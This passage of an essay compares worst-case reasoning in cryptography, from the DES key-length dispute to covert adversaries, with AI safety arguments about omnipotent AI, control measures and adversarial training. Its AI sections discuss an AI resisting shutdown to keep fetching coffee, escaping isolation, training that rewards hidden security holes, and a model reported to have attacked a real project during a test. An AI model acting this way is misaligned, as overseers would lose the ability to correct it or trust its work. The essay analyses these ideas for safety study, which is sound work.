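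### The dispute over the DES key

In the 1970s, American cryptographers and officials argued in public about how well-funded an attacker a cipher should withstand. The US National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, wanted a standard cipher for unclassified government data. It chose an IBM design and, as NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* recounts, published the details for comment in March 1975. It issued the cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are about 72 quadrillion (2^56) possible keys. Nobody outside the classified world knew a much better attack than trying them all, so the cost to attack was essentially the cost of a machine that could try every key.

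Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, then both at Stanford University, thought that such a machine was affordable. Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, recalls that he first estimated a cost of $650 million for a machine that would take a week. By the time the two men published their analysis in 1977, they had reduced this to $20 million and a day. Their design used a million chips, each testing a million keys a second:

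2^56 / (10^6 × 10^6) ≈ 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours

On average the machine would find the key halfway through its search, after 10 hours. Meissner (1976), in *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*, records that Diffie and Hellman put the cost at about $5,000 per key, which is roughly $20 million spread over five years of continuous use. They expected the cost to fall to perhaps $50 within ten years as computing got cheaper.

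The Bureau held two workshops on DES in 1976, and most of the industry experts at the first one thought Diffie and Hellman's figure of $20 million was too low. Trying every key with the Bureau's own equipment would take about 17,000 years. A purpose-built machine with a million chips could do it in 20 hours, but they estimated that it would cost $72 million, wouldn't be ready until 1990 and had only a 10–20% chance of working. Much of the disagreement was about the price of a chip, which Diffie and Hellman put at about $10 and the workshop put at $50. A Motorola representative thought an order of this kind would cost closer to $100 a chip.

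At the second workshop, Walter Tuchman of IBM said the machine would cost about $200 million and that nobody would try to build it. Others pointed out that users could change their keys often, so that each search would reveal less, or encrypt their data twice with different keys. Seymour Jeffery of the Bureau thought the 56-bit key seemed adequate against any threat of less than $50 million and perhaps inadequate against larger ones (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977, *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security*). This is the budget test with B set at $50 million, which DES passes if the machine costs $72 million and fails if it costs $20 million.

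The two sides also had different attackers in mind. Diffie told the first workshop that he and Hellman were worried about the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications. An agency of that size could presumably have afforded $72 million as easily as $20 million, so the price of chips made little difference to their case. Most defenders of DES were thinking of criminals and business rivals. Robert Morris of Bell Labs said that DES was secure enough against people with purely economic motives, but not against those with political or military aims.

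Even against thieves, the case for DES was weaker than the machine's price suggests. A $20 million machine could find thousands of keys, so a search was worthwhile for any theft that brought in more than about $5,000. John Scantlin, whose company was considering DES for large money transfers, pointed out that breaking the cipher would become much more valuable once it was the national standard.

The Bureau's definition of a good cipher combines worst-case reasoning about what adversaries know with reasoning about what an attack would cost them. It assumes that they know the algorithm and have plenty of matching plaintext and ciphertext. Even then, nobody should know a method easier than trying every key, and trying every key should cost too much relative to the value of the data.

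Outsiders could not easily check whether DES met the requirement about easier methods. The Bureau had published the algorithm, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle, but IBM had agreed with the NSA not to reveal how it designed the S-boxes, the substitution tables at the centre of DES. IBM said it had spent 17 person-years on analysis and found no shortcut. Critics replied that the tables might hide a trap door, a weakness known only to its makers. The suspicion seems to have been unfounded. In 1990 academic researchers published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful new method of attack, and DES resisted it well. IBM later disclosed that its designers had known of the method in the 1970s and built the S-boxes to withstand it.

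The complaint about key length was better supported. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) cleared the NSA of tampering with the design, but found that the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough. It also reported that the overwhelming majority of scientists the committee consulted thought DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years.

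People went on using DES for much longer than that. Wiener (1994), in *Efficient DES Key Search*, published a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. In 1997 volunteers who pooled the spare time of computers across the Internet won a public contest to find a DES key, after five months. US officials were still describing DES as far more expensive to break than researchers believed, so the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had a machine built to prove them wrong. It cost less than $250,000, and in July 1998 it found the key in another contest after 56 hours. (It was a little lucky, since the average would have been about four and a half days.)

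Diffie wrote that people could find DES keys by trying them all, and that the remaining questions were how cheaply they could do it and for what purposes. Once the machine existed, nobody could go on saying that an attack would cost tens of millions of dollars. Anyone who had recorded DES traffic in the 1980s could now decrypt it, and replacing the cipher wouldn't protect messages already recorded.

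The machine didn't show that Diffie and Hellman's figures had been right. With enough chips to find a key in 10 hours on average, it would have cost roughly $2.7 million. Hellman had told the second workshop that the computer time needed for a calculation was falling tenfold every five years. If the price of a key-search machine had fallen that fast, a $20 million machine in 1976 would have cost about $800 by 1998. Either the price fell much more slowly than he expected or $20 million was too low to begin with. Their conclusion was still sound, because it didn't depend on the exact price. A standard that people will use for decades shouldn't be open to an attack that gets cheaper every year, whether the attack costs $20 million or $200 million at first.

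Both sides therefore reasoned from cost, and they differed mainly over which attackers to count and how far ahead to look. But Diffie and Hellman also proposed a key of 128 to 256 bits, which would have made most of the estimates unnecessary, including those of the NSA's budget and the price of chips in 1990. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so with a 128-bit key their $20 million machine would need 2^72 times as long, or more than a billion billion years.

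This kind of worst-case defence makes sense when it adds little work for the defender. The main argument against a longer key was the chip makers' claim that it would delay production by a year or two, which was a small drawback compared with the gain. Few other defences can multiply the attacker's work by a trillion while much less than doubling the defender's.

### Attackers who cheat only if they can get away with it

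Cryptographers have also brought deterrence into their definitions. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), by Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, does this for people who want to compute something together without revealing their private data. For example, two companies might want to know which customers they share without showing each other their lists.

Researchers had mostly designed such systems for one of two attackers. A "semi-honest" attacker follows the rules but tries to learn what she can from the messages she receives, and a "malicious" attacker may do anything. Defending against only semi-honest attackers is often too trusting, but defending against malicious ones was often too slow to be practical. Aumann and Lindell proposed a "covert" attacker, who is willing to cheat but not if she is likely to be caught. Their definition requires that the honest side catch any attempt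 to cheat with probability at least ε, which they call the deterrence factor. (This ε is one that designers want to be large, unlike the tolerable chance of success above.)

One way to achieve this is to spot-check. Suppose one company has to prepare a scrambled program that both will use, and the other worries that it contains a trick. The first company prepares ten copies, and the second picks nine at random to unscramble and inspect. If one copy is bad, it escapes inspection one time in ten, so ε is 0.9. Reducing that chance to one in a billion this way would require a billion copies. Better methods exist for reaching that level, but they still take more work than the ten-copy check.

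Whether the spot-check deters anyone depends on what the cheat stands to gain and lose. In the deterrence test from the previous section, let the cost of an attempt be close to zero, the chance of success 1 − ε and the chance of getting caught ε. With G as the gain and L as the loss if caught, cheating doesn't pay on average if

(1 − ε)G − εL < 0, which means L > G(1 − ε)/ε

The loss has to be more than a ninth of the gain if ε is 0.9, and more than the whole gain if ε is 0.5. A company with customers and a reputation will often have that much to lose. If the loss is zero, as it might be for someone anonymous, no value of ε below 1 is enough.

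Aumann and Lindell's definition falls between worst-case reasoning and deterrence. Its guaranteed chance of detection is a worst-case claim, since it covers every way an attacker with limited computing power could cheat. Cost reasoning enters only afterwards, when someone has to judge whether that chance of getting caught will deter the people they are dealing with.

### Is it ever safe to rely on secrecy?

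In *Gaming security by obscurity*, Pavlovic (2011) argues that cryptographers have not limited the attacker enough. They no longer assume that the attacker has unlimited computing power, but they still assume that the attacker will find a program that breaks the system if one exists. Pavlovic calls this attacker "an omnipotent programmer". Real attackers have to study a system and invent a way to break it, which may take years even if the finished program runs in seconds.

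Pavlovic proposes measuring how hard an attack is to find by its logical complexity, which is roughly the number of computing steps needed to work out the attack from a full description of the system. A system would be logically secure if this number were large for every possible attack. He imagines a bank account holding $1 million, protected so that any successful attack would also yield a proof that P ≠ NP, a famous unsolved problem. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP is true, so an attack very probably exists, and it might take no time to run. But there is a $1 million prize for the proof, so a thief who worked out the attack would leave the owner with a proof worth at least as much as the stolen money.

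This departs less from Kerckhoffs than the paper's title suggests. Pavlovic assumes that the attacker can read the system's code, so the attack is obscure, not the design. He agrees that hiding a design usually works badly, citing DVD copy protection. Each disc must contain the key in order to play, so a pirate only has to find where it is.

The difficulty of inventing an attack is a real part of the cost to attack, but a defender can't safely count on it, because somebody only has to invent the attack once. Reading messages under a thousand different DES keys takes a thousand searches, but once an attack is published, everyone else only has to run it. There is also no general way to calculate logical complexity, and AI systems that search for attacks may reduce it in practice.

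Pavlovic also questions the assumption that only the attacker learns. A defender who wants to keep attackers out has to block every way in. Pavlovic argues that the advantage reverses once an attacker is inside, because the attacker has to hide every sign of the intrusion and the defender needs to spot only one. He supports this with a simple game in which the defender gives up a little territory to lure the attacker into view. The defender wins in the long run, but only if she starts with enough territory and the attacker keeps taking the bait, which Pavlovic admits real attackers are less likely to do.

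There is stronger mathematical support for keeping secret which participants in a system are cheap to corrupt. In *Resource-based Corruptions and the Combinatorics of Hidden Diversity*, Garay, Johnson and colleagues study an attacker with a fixed budget who wins by corrupting at least half the participants, whose prices vary. If the attacker knows who is cheap, the budget only has to cover the cheapest half. If the attacker knows the list of prices but not whose they are, the attacker wastes some of the budget.

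Suppose that there are 100 participants, of whom 49 will take a bribe of $1, one will take $100 and the other 50 can't be bribed. An attacker who knows which is which needs $149 to corrupt half of them. One who doesn't know can offer everybody $1, which costs $100 and wins over the 49. To find the person who will take $100, the attacker must then raise the offer by $99 for one person after another among those who refused, which takes about 26 tries on average. If the people who refuse keep the money, the total comes to about $2,700, or 18 times what the informed attacker needs. Garay and colleagues prove that, with enough participants and the right spread of prices, hiding who is cheap to bribe can multiply the necessary budget by any constant.

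If the list leaks, the attacker's cost falls back to $149. A defender can replace a leaked key in minutes, but she can't quickly change which of her colleagues would take a bribe. Diffie and Hellman objected to secret designs for the same reason. Secrecy raises the attacker's cost while it lasts, but a careful defender would make sure the system could survive without it.

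## Assuming a maximally capable AI

Cryptographers imagine attackers with great but limited powers. Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a test for advanced AI that sets no limit. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people. He described the test in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, an article on Arbital, a website of technical explanations. Developers who apply it imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it likes. If they expect the AI would then do something catastrophic, they should treat this as a bug and change the design, even if they are sure the AI will never have such power.

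No lock or wall could pass this test, since an omniscient AI knows every password and an omnipotent one can open every door. What matters is what the AI would choose to do. The deterrence test from earlier shows why. An attacker stays away if pG − C − qL < 0, where G is the gain from a successful attack. An omnipotent AI is certain to succeed, pays nothing to try and has no reason to fear punishment. So p = 1, C = 0 and q = 0, and the condition becomes

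G < 0

Only its own preferences can deter a maximally capable AI, so it leaves people alone only if it would count a successful attack as a loss. An AI can also meet Yudkowsky's standard without using unlimited power well, if it notices that something strange has happened and suspends itself until a person has checked.

His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can be very confident of an upper limit on what an advanced AI can do, or on how fast it can do it.
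2. A design that is safe only within such a limit would harm people if the AI exceeded it.
3. Developers can choose other designs, which would be safe either way.
4. Safety should therefore not depend on the limit.

Programmers could watch an AI for unexpected gains in ability and press a pause button if they see one, but this works only if the AI gains ability more slowly than they can react. Yudkowsky would have the AI itself detect the gain and pause until a programmer approves it, so that nobody has to guess how fast it might improve. He would also have the AI use only methods that people have approved, rather than any method they haven't forbidden, so that it leaves new options alone even if thousands suddenly open up.

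He compares a failed test to a software bug at NASA. If engineers found that a rocket's engines would explode whenever four planets lined up, they would conclude that the program handled some general case wrongly and fix it, even if no such alignment was due for a century.

Yudkowsky uses worst-case reasoning for the main defence and estimates of the AI's actual abilities for the backup. He proposes that developers first assume every barrier will fail, and design the AI to be harmless anyway. They should then assume that this design has failed, and add barriers that could stop an AI with realistic powers. For example, after designing an AI that doesn't want unapproved contact with the outside world, they might still put its hardware in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* compares such measures to the concrete shell around a nuclear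 reactor, which engineers build even though they don't intend the core to melt.

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* considers an AI that unexpectedly gets access to the Internet. A "directed" AI would use the access for good, and a "limited" one would ignore it because nobody had approved its use. Either approach could serve as the main defence. Cutting the cable and confining the AI count as "opposing" it, and Yudkowsky wants these measures only as a fallback.

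### Security mindset and ordinary paranoia

The omnipotence test applies what Yudkowsky calls security mindset. He took the term from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who has criticised worst-case thinking as a guide to decisions. In MIRI's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Yudkowsky contrasts security mindset with the more common habit of imagining attacks and blocking each one.

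His example is a computer that has to check passwords. A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines an attacker reading the password file, so the programmer stores it in a protected part of the disk, and may also encrypt it and hide the key somewhere else. But the computer must be able to decrypt the file to check a password, and an attacker may find a way to make it do so.

Hiding more keys helps less than it seems to, because a single bug could expose them all. Suppose the programmer uses seven keys and an attacker has a 10% chance of stealing each. If the thefts were independent, the chance of losing all seven would be one in ten million. But if there is a 1% chance that the attacker finds a bug that lets them read the whole disk, the risk is at least 1%, or 100,000 times what the programmer thought.

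A programmer with security mindset would rather not depend on the file staying secret, so she stores a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file learns only the hashes, and typing in a hash won't open the account.

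The thief can still hash guesses until one matches, so security depends on how much computation guessing takes. The programmer mixes a random string, called a salt, into each password before hashing it, so that the thief can't look up the answer in a ready-made table of common passwords. She also keeps the file hard to access, in case the hash has a flaw she doesn't know about.

Security mindset thus mainly means asking which of one's own assumptions could be wrong. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* gives an example in which the faulty assumption is hard to see. Someone builds a password checker that can reply only "Yep" or "Nope", proves mathematically that it never accepts a wrong password, and locks the machine in a fortress. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover how long the checker takes to reply. The program compares passwords one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch,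 so a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to reject. There are about 2 × 10^28 possible passwords of 20 lower-case letters. By timing the replies, an attacker can find one letter at a time and has to test at most 26 × 20 = 520 candidates, though she must repeat each test many times to average out random delays.

### Rare failures and deliberate search

Yudkowsky uses some arithmetic to show why a program that never fails in ordinary use can still fail under attack. Suppose a program takes in one kilobyte at a time. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8000 possible inputs, or about 10^2,400. Suppose also that 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but as a share of all inputs it is tiny:

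10^100 / 10^2,400 = 10^−2,300

If the program had received a billion random inputs a second since the Big Bang, or about 4 × 10^26 in total, the chance that even one was bad would be about one in 10^2,273.

Someone who understands the program doesn't have to choose inputs at random. Perhaps the program misbehaves whenever about 960 of the 1,000 bytes match a pattern in its code. That would give roughly the right number of bad inputs, and anyone who read the code could copy the pattern and produce a bad input in minutes. Years of faultless operation would be excellent evidence that the program handles random inputs correctly, but almost no evidence that it could withstand this attacker.

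The arithmetic shows that rarity is no protection, but not that an attacker will succeed. A particular 128-bit key is one of about 3 × 10^38 possible keys, which is a far larger fraction than the bad inputs make up of all inputs. Yet with a good cipher, nobody knows a practical way to find that key. The cost to attack depends on whether the bad cases have a pattern that a search can exploit, and counting them doesn't reveal that.

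Yudkowsky adds that the search matters more than the malice behind it. Any process that strongly selects for some result can push a system into states its designers never imagined, even if nobody is trying to break it. This claim is relevant to AI training, which is also a search.

### Do the premises hold?

The claim that nobody can be sure of an AI's limits is easy to support. Yudkowsky notes that a program can make a computer with no network connection transmit on mobile-phone frequencies just by controlling how the computer reads its memory. If the people who build computers overlooked that, developers could easily overlook other ways for an AI to escape its isolation.

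Some limits are much firmer than others. Few cryptographers expect any AI to guess a random 128-bit key, but an omniscient AI would know it by definition. A developer who applies the omnipotence test therefore treats a barrier this strong like a flimsy one, and ignores some of the best information available. Yudkowsky himself relies on such information in the fallback measures, which he says should hold as long as the AI can't break what people take to be the laws of physics.

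In a comment on the omnipotence test, a reader named Paul argued that developers can bound some gaps in ability between AI systems well enough, as opposed to gaps between AI and people. He thought it would be nice, but very ambitious, for an AI whose parts check each other to stay safe even if only one part became omniscient. He didn't expect large gaps to open up unnoticed, and thought developers could say fairly precisely how small a gap has to be.

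A defender of the test replied that the developers should then build the AI to detect when one part gets too far ahead, and to limit that part or shut down. A third reader pointed out that Paul had said a large gap was unlikely, not that it would be harmless. The defender's reply is good if the detector takes little work to build, since a small precaution can be worthwhile even against an improbable failure. If the detector takes years of work, its value depends on how likely the gap is, and the test was supposed to make that likelihood irrelevant.

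A commenter on *AI safety mindset* said that a call for security mindset is often an implicit claim about costs. Researchers who spend their time on an exotic failure have less time for more likely ones, such as a safety method that makes an AI 100 times as expensive to run, so they may have to choose which failure to risk. Yudkowsky accepts that NASA's standard would be a poor use of effort for an ordinary word processor, and defends it only where a failure would be catastrophic and nobody could fix it afterwards.

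A design that is safe only within a limit is, almost by definition, dangerous beyond it. Yudkowsky's inference from this is more doubtful. Unlike a planetary alignment, which does eventually happen, an omnipotent AI will never exist, and an impossible scenario exposes a real flaw only if the same flaw could appear in a possible one. Yudkowsky thinks it could, because an AI that fails the test prefers some harmful outcome to all the acceptable ones and may therefore look for ways to bring it about. Even if the search finds nothing, he says, the developers have used computing power to search for ways to hurt them. This argument is persuasive for an AI that searches widely for ways to reach a goal, but less so for one that considers only a narrow range of actions and would do harm only if somebody gave it powers it never looks for.

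The premise that other designs are available is the weakest, because nobody has shown that any useful advanced AI would pass. How to build one is "a major open problem", according to Arbital. Even an off-switch is difficult. An AI whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't fetch coffee while it's off. If its developers reward it for having an off-switch, it still has a reason to keep anyone from pressing the switch. If they make it want the switch pressed whenever people want that, it has a reason to influence what people want. And if they make it want to shut down after someone presses the switch, it may first create another AI to fetch the coffee.

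Researchers are still looking for a design that would stay safe however capable the AI became. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose an AI that understands the world to any depth but has no preferences about what happens in it. They would limit its goals and its means of acting, but not its intelligence. If that worked, learning more would not by itself make the AI dangerous. The design is still an aspiration, so it doesn't settle whether such an AI is possible.

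Yudkowsky's simpler suggestion, an AI that pauses when it gains a new ability, also requires assuming that the AI can reliably recognise one. He admits that such a system might fail through some other mistake, but prefers that problem to a system that does harm even when it works as intended.

If no available design passes, the conclusion no longer follows. Developers can then either rely on a limit they aren't sure of or not build the AI. Yudkowsky's advice to anyone asked for an unhackable system that the world will depend on is, "Please don't have the fate of the world depend on that." That is good advice for people who can refuse, but it helps little when others have already built the AI.

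### Should people assume unlimited power?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to plan around an all-powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They describe loss of control as happening in two steps, in which growing capability gives an AI power and the AI then uses that power against human interests. People who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, tend to think the first step is unstoppable and try to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on preventing growing capability from giving AI power.

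They think this is feasible because an AI gets much of its power from people who decide to trust it. If a robot told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anybody let such a system make important decisions. Organisations can also give an AI only the access it needs for each task, make its actions reversible, audit it and install automatic cut-offs. These measures resemble Yudkowsky's list of approved methods, except that people impose them from outside and don't rely on the AI to accept them.

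Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far outperform people, because people can use AI too. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams of humans with simple tools at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that chance limits performance in such areas and that humans are already close to the limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that assuming the worst creates its own risks. If governments expect superintelligence, they may try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. That would make AI easier to supervise, but many services would then depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all. It would also concentrate power in the companies and governments that control those models, which worries Narayanan and Kapoor more than a rogue AI does. They prefer measures that would help whether or not the worst-case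 assumption is correct, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group agrees that some tasks have a limit beyond which nobody can improve, but sees no reason to put that limit at the human level. An observer in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were as good as political forecasting could get. Researchers later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and teams of them did better still. That history makes it risky to assume that the current best is the limit, though it doesn't show how much further AI could go.

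The AI Futures Project also accepts that controls of this kind are useful, and that they might work indefinitely if AI stayed close to today's abilities and rarely acted on its own. But it expects AI to advance beyond that, and thinks such an AI should be compared to a hostile spy agency. Good passwords stop ordinary criminals, but an organization that fears foreign spies also has to worry about its own staff's loyalty. By analogy, developers should make sure that a very capable AI doesn't want to harm them, because they can't count on keeping it out of everything that matters.

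The AI Futures Project also doubts that organisations will be as careful as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, since the most aggressive adopters set the pace. The July 2026 test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project is some evidence for this, because safety specialists were running the evaluation and the model still got the chance to harm real people.

They also disagree about how to treat uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before better measurements settled the question. They reject attempts to put a probability on AI catastrophe because there are no similar past events or precise models to base one on. The AI Futures Project replies that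 people also disagree widely about the risk of nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't call speculative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasts put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 below 16% and another quarter put it above 40%. The AI Futures Project adds that great uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if one were safe. This is right in general, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite act that way, since they recommend precautions that would help even if their own view is wrong.

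In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan called the framework correct unless a discontinuity arises, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. He wrote in a separate online note that people stay in control partly because work still has to pass through them, and that this could change if AI systems improved themselves without any human involvement. He thinks regulators should focus on fully autonomous self-improvement rather than on how much computing power a model uses. His position therefore also depends on a limit, that AI development continues to need people, and he would have governments try to preserve it. Yudkowsky would say that safety shouldn't rest on that limit.

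### Six reasons for assuming the worst

Someone who says "suppose the AI can do anything" may be making a prediction or only posing a hypothetical problem. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) distinguishes six reasons for assuming the worst and argues that people who confuse them reason badly. (Alignment is the attempt to make AI pursue the aims its developers intend.) One way to tell the reasons apart is to consider how someone relying on each should respond to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched.

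| Reason for assuming the worst | Answer to "that is far-fetched" |
|---|---|
| Something is searching for a way to cause harm | Such an action is rare among all actions, but a powerful search is selecting for actions like it. |
| Most of the possibilities are bad | It isn't far-fetched. Let's argue about how common the bad cases are. |
| A solution to the hardest case also works in easier ones | It may well be unlikely, but a solution would work whatever the facts turn out to be. |
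| Effort makes the most difference if things are worse than expected | It is unlikely, but it's where work would help most. |
| Many unlikely things could each ruin the outcome | This one probably won't happen, but it's worth preventing along with the others. |
| People are usually too optimistic about their plans | Plans that looked this safe have often gone wrong. |

The first five answers in the table follow Shlegeris. He credits the over-optimism reason to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt but doesn't answer it. The table's answer to that reason seems the natural one.

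Shlegeris largely agrees with Yudkowsky about an AI that is searching for a way to cause harm. Ten clever people who inspect its proposals will probably miss something, and the rarity of disastrous actions is no protection, because the AI is looking for them. A critic of this argument has to show that nothing is searching for disastrous actions, that none exist, or that they are too hard to find.

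The claim that most possibilities are bad doesn't depend on a hostile search. If most of the AIs that training could produce are misaligned, developers will probably get a misaligned one even though the training process isn't designed to make one. If half of them were well-behaved, developers would have an even chance of getting a good one, but those odds wouldn't hold under a hostile search.

Cryptographers also test ciphers against strong attackers because they want a general solution. AI researchers can do the same, for instance by looking for a safety method that works without any tools for inspecting a model's internals, even if they expect to have such tools. This approach fails when the worst case has no solution, as often happens in machine learning. Researchers may then learn more from a milder assumption that they can defend with evidence.

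The argument about effort depends on a model of how work changes the odds. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of a good outcome, P, follows an S-shaped curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

Here a is the amount of progress in alignment and d is the difficulty of the problem. Extra progress raises P, the chance of a good outcome, at a rate of P(1 − P). This rate is 0.25 when P is 50% but only about 0.01 when P is 1% or 99%, so the same small amount of progress does about 25 times as much good at 50%. Someone who thinks a good outcome is likely should therefore prepare for a world somewhat worse than they expect, while someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain should work on whatever might help if things turn out better than expected. The argument is not a reason to focus on the very worst case, because extra work hardly matters if failure is practically certain. It also leaves out how many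 people are already working on each scenario, which could change the answer.

Shlegeris calls the concern about many unlikely failures "Murphyjitsu". One of his examples is a terrorist who joins the team labelling an AI's training data and corrupts it. He doesn't think this is likely, but suspects there are about a hundred scenarios as plausible. If each had a 0.5% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. It can therefore be a mistake to ignore all the scenarios because each one is far-fetched.

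The researcher Mary Phuong suggested separating such arguments into reasons to believe that things will go badly and reasons to work on the worlds where they do. A hostile search, a high share of bad possibilities and a record of over-optimism are reasons to expect a bad outcome. Wanting a general solution and wanting to do the most good are reasons to work on bad cases, whether or not one expects them. Murphyjitsu belongs partly to each group, since the individual failures are unlikely but their total probability may be high.

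Separating reasons for working on the worst case from reasons for expecting it clears up much of the argument over the omnipotence test. People use the test as a design rule mainly because they want a solution that doesn't depend on uncertain facts, so it's no objection that omnipotence is far-fetched. But the test doesn't estimate how powerful AI will be or how likely it is to turn hostile, so anyone who concludes from it that disaster is probable needs separate evidence.

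### Is the training process an adversary?

Developers train most AI models by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to improve its score on some task. Shlegeris says he had been confusing this procedure with the AI it produces. A misaligned AI may look for a way past its overseers, so blocking nine of its ten ways out achieves little if it can find the tenth. Gradient descent doesn't search for ways to cause harm, so the risk from training depends on how common dangerous models are among those it might produce. If a new method reduces that share from 1% to 0.5%, the developers have halved their risk.

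Quintin Pope makes a broader case against security mindset in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks on a computer will soon block almost none, because attackers switch to the ones that work. But he argues that a training method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time is close to a full solution, because gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat the method.

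Pope also thinks that intuitions from security transfer badly to machine learning. Adding the salt after hashing a password instead of before makes the salt nearly useless, but researchers can swap neighbouring layers of many AI models and lose little performance. He adds that nobody is perfectly robust, since extreme pain or hunger could make even a very moral person act badly. He thinks the important thing is whether a person or an AI tries to avoid the situations that would corrupt it.

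Pope accepts that users attack AI models after release, and that a misaligned AI would be an adversary. He denies only that the possibility of a misaligned AI makes today's attempts to train good values a contest with an enemy. He and Yudkowsky both want developers to try to avoid creating a hostile AI, but they disagree about how hard that is.

Even if Pope is right about gradient descent, a 1% failure rate may be too high. If developers used his method with a 99% success rate in 20 independent training runs, the chance of at least one misaligned AI would be 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Whether they could tolerate that risk depends on how much damage one such AI could do.

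A later essay, *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, argues that security mindset applies even without an enemy. Developers who train an AI rely on safety assumptions, for example that their data won't teach it anything dangerous. They also want it to become better than they are at working out what is true. If an assumption is false, a sufficiently capable AI may discover this or something that follows from it, in which case the developers would be safer with a less capable AI. They want it to behave as if the assumption were true, but training pushes it to act on what is true. The essay concludes that developers can treat this conflict as adversarial.

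It supports this with an experiment on insects by the biologist Michael Wade, who repeatedly selected groups with few adults. Some groups evolved to have fewer offspring, as one might expect, but others developed more slowly or ate more of one another's eggs and larvae. This didn't require an adversary, because Wade was selecting for a low number of adults and there were several ways to reach it.

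One commenter on the essay objected that a false assumption can cause harm whether or not the system discovers it. A nuclear reactor can melt down because of a design mistake, even though it understands nothing. An intelligent system might also discover that an assumption is false and either ignore it or tell people. The objection is sound. An AI's ability to discover a mistake is dangerous only if something leads it to exploit that mistake.

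Training can sometimes provide that push. In the essay's example, developers reward an AI for writing useful programs and penalise it for any security holes they find, so they give full marks to a useful program with a hole they can't detect. If secure programs score just as well, training doesn't favour the insecure ones, and hidden holes remain accidents that developers can try to make less frequent. But if leaving a hole makes a program faster or easier to write, programs with hidden holes will tend to score higher, and training will select for them.

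Pope's 99% figure is a good guide for flaws that training produces by accident, but a poor one for flaws that earn a higher score. Further training can make those higher-scoring flaws more common, and the developers won't see the increase if their tests can't detect them.

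## Objections to worst-case reasoning from security practice

Bruce Schneier popularized the term "security mindset", but he is also one of the best-known critics of assuming the worst. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, Schneier (2010) recalls a security conference that year where a moderator asked a panel of experts for their nightmare scenarios. Most described large attacks on the power grid, communications or the financial system, while Schneier answered that his nightmare was people continuing to talk about their nightmares.

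Schneier defines worst-case thinking as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. A security mindset doesn't require this, because it is a way of finding failures and doesn't determine how to respond to them. An engineer who inspects a bank might list 40 ways to rob it, including a tunnel from the building next door. A worst-case thinker would act as if robbers were certain to dig the tunnel, but the engineer can estimate what it would cost them and what a sensor in the floor would cost the bank, and she may decide against the sensor.

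Schneier's objections to worst-case reasoning matter most when precautions are burdensome. They have less force against cryptographers who choose a long key, because it requires little extra computation.

### Schneier's four objections

Schneier first objects that worst-case thinking counts only half of the costs and benefits. If a precaution costs c and would prevent a loss L that has a probability p, it pays for itself on average when

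p > c/L

A precaution that costs $1 million a year and would prevent a $50 million loss is worth buying if the yearly chance of the loss is above 2%. Someone who acts as if the loss were certain would buy it even if the chance were one in a thousand, when it would save only $50,000 a year on average. Overreaction can also do harm that isn't financial. Schneier mentions airport staff who harass 93-year-old women, and he argues that a frightened public gives terrorists what they want even when their bombs fail. In the deterrence test, overreaction raises the attacker's gain, G.

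The best reply is that averages are a poor guide to losses that can't be undone. Suppose a company can take a gamble every year, with a 99% chance of growing by 10% and a 1% chance of going bankrupt. Its average growth is 0.99 × 1.1 − 1, or about 9% a year, which favors gambling every time. But if it does, its chance of surviving 100 years is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and its chance of surviving 500 years is under 1%. The average stays high only because the rare survivors are enormous. Few people would accept this gamble if the stake were humanity instead of a company.

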